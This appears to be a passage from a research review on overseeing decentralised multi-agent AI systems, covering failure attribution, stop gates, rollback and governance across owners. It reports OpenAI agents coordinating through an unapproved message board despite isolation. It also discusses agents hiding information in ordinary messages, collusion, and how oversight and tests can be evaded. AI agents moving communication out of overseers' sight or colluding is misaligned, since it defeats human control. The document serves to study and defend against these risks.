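One of their games shows why. Each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, although the group gains as much from each contribution. Agents also see only how many others contributed, not which ones, so they can't withhold help from a particular free-rider. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can retaliate against a partner that betrays them, which probably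 explains some of the difference between the two studies. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the selection rule explains the difference.

In both studies, a language model wrote each strategy once and ordinary code played it. This makes large groups practical to run and lets a developer read a strategy before using it. But the players couldn't reconsider during a game, whereas agents in a working team could.

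### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon seemed to show many examples of emergent behaviour. Its agents founded a religion about crustaceans, discussed their own consciousness and wrote manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this behaviour came from people.

Software wakes most of the agents at regular intervals, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced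 by people, and the rest were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% may be too low, because an agent that wakes regularly can decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, its score will be √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time will score 0.71 and count as unclear, even with no human involvement. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. But skipping posts in this way can't push the score above 1, so it doesn't explain the large group that Li attributes to human influence.

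Li checks the method mainly by using a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. But Li reports the result inconsistently, writing in one place that agents influenced by people returned first and in another that the autonomous ones did.

Regular posting on Moltbook doesn't show that an agent's ideas are its own, because people write the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of emergent behaviour, even though its agents did read and answer one another.

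METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated for several days in July 2026 through a shared message board that nobody had approved. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), says in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working in a separate environment.

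Similar agents with similar tasks may each have had the same reason to use the board, so the incident doesn't show how much of their behaviour was strictly emergent. The agents were designed to be independent, with no links between them, yet they communicated through the board, so a group's real topology can differ from its design. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed what they did once they could read each other's messages.

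## Overseeing and correcting a system without a centre

The people overseeing a group of agents can't rely on its design to know what it is doing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. Suppose the company-report team has just sent clients a report with the wrong debt figure. Its operator now has to see what the agents are doing, find the cause of the mistake, stop or reverse harmful actions, and limit what the team may change about itself.

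| Task | Orchestrator | Peers | Peers with central controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what the group is doing | Read the orchestrator's log | Collect and combine every agent's log | Make every agent write to one log |
| Find the cause of a failure | Trace assignments and results through the orchestrator | Trace handoffs, perhaps along links that have since changed | Record each agent's inputs and the links at the time |
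| Stop or reverse an action | Stop the orchestrator, then any workers still running | Reach every agent | Send all outside actions through one gate |
| Limit self-modification | Approve changes in one place | Check each agent's changes to itself | Let agents propose changes, but adopt them centrally |

In the mixed design in the last column, the peers divide and route the work. An orchestrated team may need the same controls. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while each sub-agent controls its own actions without knowing the wider context. The orchestrator's log may therefore show which sub-agent received an assignment but not why it went wrong.

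### Finding the step that caused a failure

Here is a short log of the faulty report, from a team that also has a checking agent:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News agent | Asks the accounts agent for the company's total debt |
| 2 | Accounts agent | Misses a $12 million loan and reports $40 million instead of $52 million |
| 3 | News agent | Adds a lawsuit and comments that the debt is low |
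| 4 | Checking agent | Compares the $40 million with the accounts and approves it |
| 5 | Writer | Writes a report that gives the debt as $40 million |

The writer gave the clients the wrong answer, but it only repeated what it had received. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for this, called Who&When. They look for the decisive error, which they define as

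(i\*, t\*) = the earliest (i, t) for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Here τ is the record of the run, Z is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run that would have followed if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*.

Correcting step 2 or step 4 would have fixed the report, as would correcting step 5 if the writer had looked up the figure for itself. Correcting the comment at step 3 would have left the figure wrong. Step 2 is the earliest step where a correction would have worked, so the accounts agent is responsible.

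A later benchmark, TraceElephant, would attribute the failure to the checking agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, reasons that a mistake is still recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it, so the decisive step is the one where that agent fails to catch it. A developer could sensibly repair either that step or the one where the mistake was made. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that analysts can reasonably attribute the same failure to different steps, and *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault together.

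Errors can also combine. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a 15-step run in which agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, a programming language. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of its operators. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution based on them. The group answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully fixing the answer, so they blame step 12, where a correction would have helped most. A language model estimated these effects, and nobody reran the agents to check them.

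### How accurate automatic attribution is

Finding the decisive error by hand is slow. Three expert annotators spent a total of 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o. It identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once. It found the exact step more often when given the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with about 100 steps, its accuracy was close to zero.

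DCFA, a method that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, works in two stages. First, a model lists suspicious steps, maps which steps influenced which, and proposes one as the cause of the failure. DCFA then follows the map in both directions from that step and estimates how much correcting each step would improve the final answer. Averaged over six models, it found the right step in 44.8% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method they tested. The second stage raised overall accuracy by less than three percentage points and increased the running time from about 32 seconds to 300.

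DCFA requires the correct answer to the task, which the operator of a working system usually doesn't have. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works without that answer. EMFA traces how errors pass from step to step or persist in loops, then uses a model to judge which of up to four candidate corrections would have made the run succeed.

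Newer models have also improved at the task without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of them to find the step. These are results on Who&When's short logs, which have at most 10 steps, and its long ones, which have up to 130:

| Method | Sees the correct answer? | Short logs | Long logs |
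|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1-671B | Yes | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | Yes | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Not stated | 50.8% | 35.7% |

A strong recent model therefore does about as well by itself as the specialised methods do with older models. The comparison is rough because, judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. EMFA's lead over the previous best method on long logs is also small, at two logs out of 58.

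Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own best answers were right in only 14.3%. The researchers conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. This is plausible, but the classifiers were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models weren't, so some of the gap may come from that training.

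Better logs also help to trace failures. Who&When records what each agent produced, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues recorded both for 220 failed runs. When an attribution agent saw only the outputs, it identified the step responsible for the failure 17% of the time and the agent responsible 54% of the time. With the full record, it identified the step 30% of the time and the agent 66% of the time. When it could also rerun parts of the system, its accuracy on steps rose to 33%.

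These results are weak evidence about decentralised groups, because the runs in both benchmarks come from systems with a central coordinator or, in some of TraceElephant's, from a single agent. Both benchmarks also rely on the assumption that only one agent acts at a time. Peers that work in parallel have no single sequence of steps, which could make attribution harder. Attribution is also difficult in systems with a centre. In Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, the attribution agent found only 8% of decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

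Qi and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems rarely change their structure in response to a diagnosis, which may be for the best at current accuracy. Even with the most accurate method in the table, a team that automatically repaired whichever step was identified as the cause would repair the wrong step nearly half the time on short logs and almost two-thirds of the time on long ones. Patterns across many failures are more reliable. On Zhang and colleagues' long logs, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual runs. An operator could wait for such a pattern before changing an agent or removing a link.

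### Stopping and reversing actions

Stopping an orchestrator prevents it from assigning more work, but workers that have already started may keep running. In a peer group, the order to stop has to reach every agent. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of missing it, at least one will keep running about 10% of the time.

Agents that coordinate without a centre still depend on infrastructure that somebody controls, so a company that runs all ten of them can avoid this problem by cutting off something they share, such as their access to the language model.

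A less drastic option is a gate, a program that handles all the group's emails, payments and publications. Closing the gate stops these actions whichever agent requested them. People could also approve actions at the gate, but this quickly takes up a lot of staff time. If a group attempts 1,000 outside actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take 33 hours, a day's work for about four people. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight of these systems can become overloaded before people can intervene. Operators would probably have to require approval only for actions that are dangerous or impossible to undo.

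CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues tested on live servers, has part of such a gate for emails and payments, and can undo many other changes. But its tests involved conflicts between well-behaved agents, so they don't show that it would stop a harmful action. CoAct requires agents to agree before acting, which offers little protection if they share a mistaken belief.

Neither approach can recall a report that clients have already read. The operator can only send a correction, and needs a record of who received the original.

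### Limiting what a group may change

To return an evolving group to an earlier state, an operator needs a complete copy of that state. This includes each agent's model, instructions and tools, the links between the agents, the router's settings and all retained experience. With such copies, the operator could handle each proposed change in four steps:

- Make the change in a copy of the group while the original keeps working.
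- Run both versions on the same tests, some of which check safety.
- Adopt the new version only if it passes, and keep the old one.
- Monitor the new version, and go back to the old one if results get worse.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a faulty version can pass by chance. Suppose a new version leaks a confidential document in 5% of the tasks that involve one. It has a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent tests without a leak (0.95²⁰), and a 5% chance of getting through 60. Evolution increases the risk because the group can keep proposing new versions. If it proposes ten with this fault and each faces its own 60 such tests, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes.

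Some limits should therefore not depend on tests. If only a human editor has the password for publishing reports, no change to the agents' prompts, links or memories will let them publish by themselves, unless they find another route. An instruction not to publish is weaker, because evolution can change it. Fixed permissions work equally well whether the group has an orchestrator or only peers, as long as a program outside the group enforces them.

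Restoring an earlier version is harder when each agent has a private memory. Suppose the accounts agent wrongly concludes on Tuesday that newspapers' debt figures are reliable, and on Wednesday the news agent stores an example of their joint work that relies on this conclusion. If the operator restores only the accounts agent to Monday's version, the news agent may reintroduce the mistake. Restoring both agents to Monday's versions would remove the mistake, but also everything useful they have learned since.

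The evidence for these controls is uneven:

| Control | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Attribution improved in TraceElephant's three systems | Combining logs from peers that work in parallel |
| Trial before a change | ToCoMAS kept changes that raised its reward | Requiring safety tests before each change |
| Learning in batches | Symphony-Coord lost little accuracy by learning after every ten tasks | Having a person or program check each batch |
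| Fixed constraints | ToCoMAS rejected structures with missing handoffs or mismatched memory access | Using fixed permissions to contain a group that has become unsafe |
| Return to an earlier version | CoAgent undid individual actions | Restoring a whole group and its memories |

Most of the tests in the middle column measured performance, not safety. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found little evidence about what happens when a repaired system starts learning again. Returning to an earlier version may therefore only delay a problem if the group then has the same experiences. Tests also have to continue after a change, because agents can drift suddenly after behaving safely for a long time.

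### Does spreading authority help?

One argument for decentralisation is that no agent can direct all the others. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), for instance, makes the separation of power a foundation for economies of autonomous agents. DeLM gives this argument a little support, because its shared log preserved the kind of warning that an orchestrator had played down.

This protection is weaker if the agents have the same flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute published in Australia in 2025, identifies six ways in which a group can fail even if one organisation controls every agent:

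- One agent's unreliable work affects the others.
- Messages lose information, or agents misread them.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what the others know or want.
- Agents pursue goals that make sense individually but harm the group.

Two of these, similar models and mutual reinforcement, undermine the idea that peers will restrain one another. Ten copies of one model may have equal authority and still all approve the same harmful action. The analysis recommends testing a group in simulations first, then gradually increasing its exposure to real consequences. It doesn't propose treatments for the six failures.

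Another argument is that people can read the messages between agents, while much of what happens inside a single large model is hidden. But Chen and colleagues' results show that reading outputs alone is often not enough to find a mistake. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents' communication could drift until people can't understand it, or that agents could hide information in ordinary-looking messages. Orchestrated teams exchange messages too, so readability supports using several agents more than it supports removing the centre.

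Isolating part of a peer group may also be easier, since the other agents don't depend on one controller. If the news agent starts repeating false claims, the operator can cut its links and let the others continue. But this works only if the operator knows all the links. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated.

The opposing view is that a group without a centre has no obvious point at which to inspect or stop it, and no clearly responsible agent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that multi-agent systems have no equivalent of the chain of command that settles who is ultimately responsible in a human organisation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, say that accountability is hard to trace when many agents contribute to a result, and that central oversight of large networks may not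 be possible.

For a group with one owner, the objection about stopping is weaker than it looks, because the owner can control the agents' shared infrastructure. The objection about finding causes is more serious, because changing links and private memories make it harder to reconstruct what happened. The available benchmarks don't measure how much harder. The mixed design seems the best choice for such a group, since it can keep complete logs and gate outside actions without needing an orchestrator to direct the work.

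### Networks with many owners

Failures are harder to investigate and correct when nobody controls the whole network. Suppose a bank supplies the accounts agent, a publisher supplies the news agent and a third firm supplies the writer. The bank can stop its own agent or restore an earlier version, but it can't do the same to the other two. If the firms share only finished work, an investigator has little more than the agents' outputs. Under that condition, Chen and colleagues' attribution agent found the right step just 17% of the time.

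Reid and colleagues' report is the Gradient Institute's follow-up to its 2025 analysis, which covered only systems under one organisation. It distinguishes three situations:

- Under singular governance, one organisation can act on every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. None can control the whole system alone, and their interests may conflict.
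- In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. Failures can affect whole populations of agents.

Which controls are available, and who can use them, depends on the situation. A firm that tested its agents thoroughly under its own rules can't assume that the same controls will work once those agents deal with parties outside the firm.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider much larger future networks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack this ability. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. If the network had enough such skills and routed tasks well, it could become generally capable without any developer having built or tested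 a generally capable system. This might happen suddenly if someone introduced a better way to coordinate the agents.

They add that a group can behave harmfully in ways its members' individual properties don't predict. Their examples are collusion and coordination failures, for which they cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* takes up the patchwork hypothesis and points to the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

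Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade services, the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check code, payments and messages before they affected the real world. Monitors would look for groups of agents that solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for tightly connected clusters that persist over time.

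Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers are useful together only if they fail in different ways. If each of the four independently misses 10% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets through. But if 1% of harmful actions exploit a weakness that all four share, at least one in 100 gets through. The framework is a proposal and includes no test of how often real defences share weaknesses. It also requires someone to run the gateways and decide which agents may enter, so it suits a federated network better than the open internet, where no one has this authority.

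Responsibility is also harder to assign when agents have different owners. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* warns that human operators may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. It calls for a model of how evidence about each contribution should pass along a chain of delegation. For the company report, this evidence would include what the bank's agent received, what it returned and who agreed to check it.

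Even with a perfect record, the firms could disagree about which of them should pay for the mistake. Under Who&When's rule, the accounts agent made the decisive error, which suggests the bank should pay, but under TraceElephant's rule the checking agent made it, which suggests the checker's supplier should. A single owner can repair both agents without choosing between the rules, but separate firms would need to agree on one before anything went wrong.
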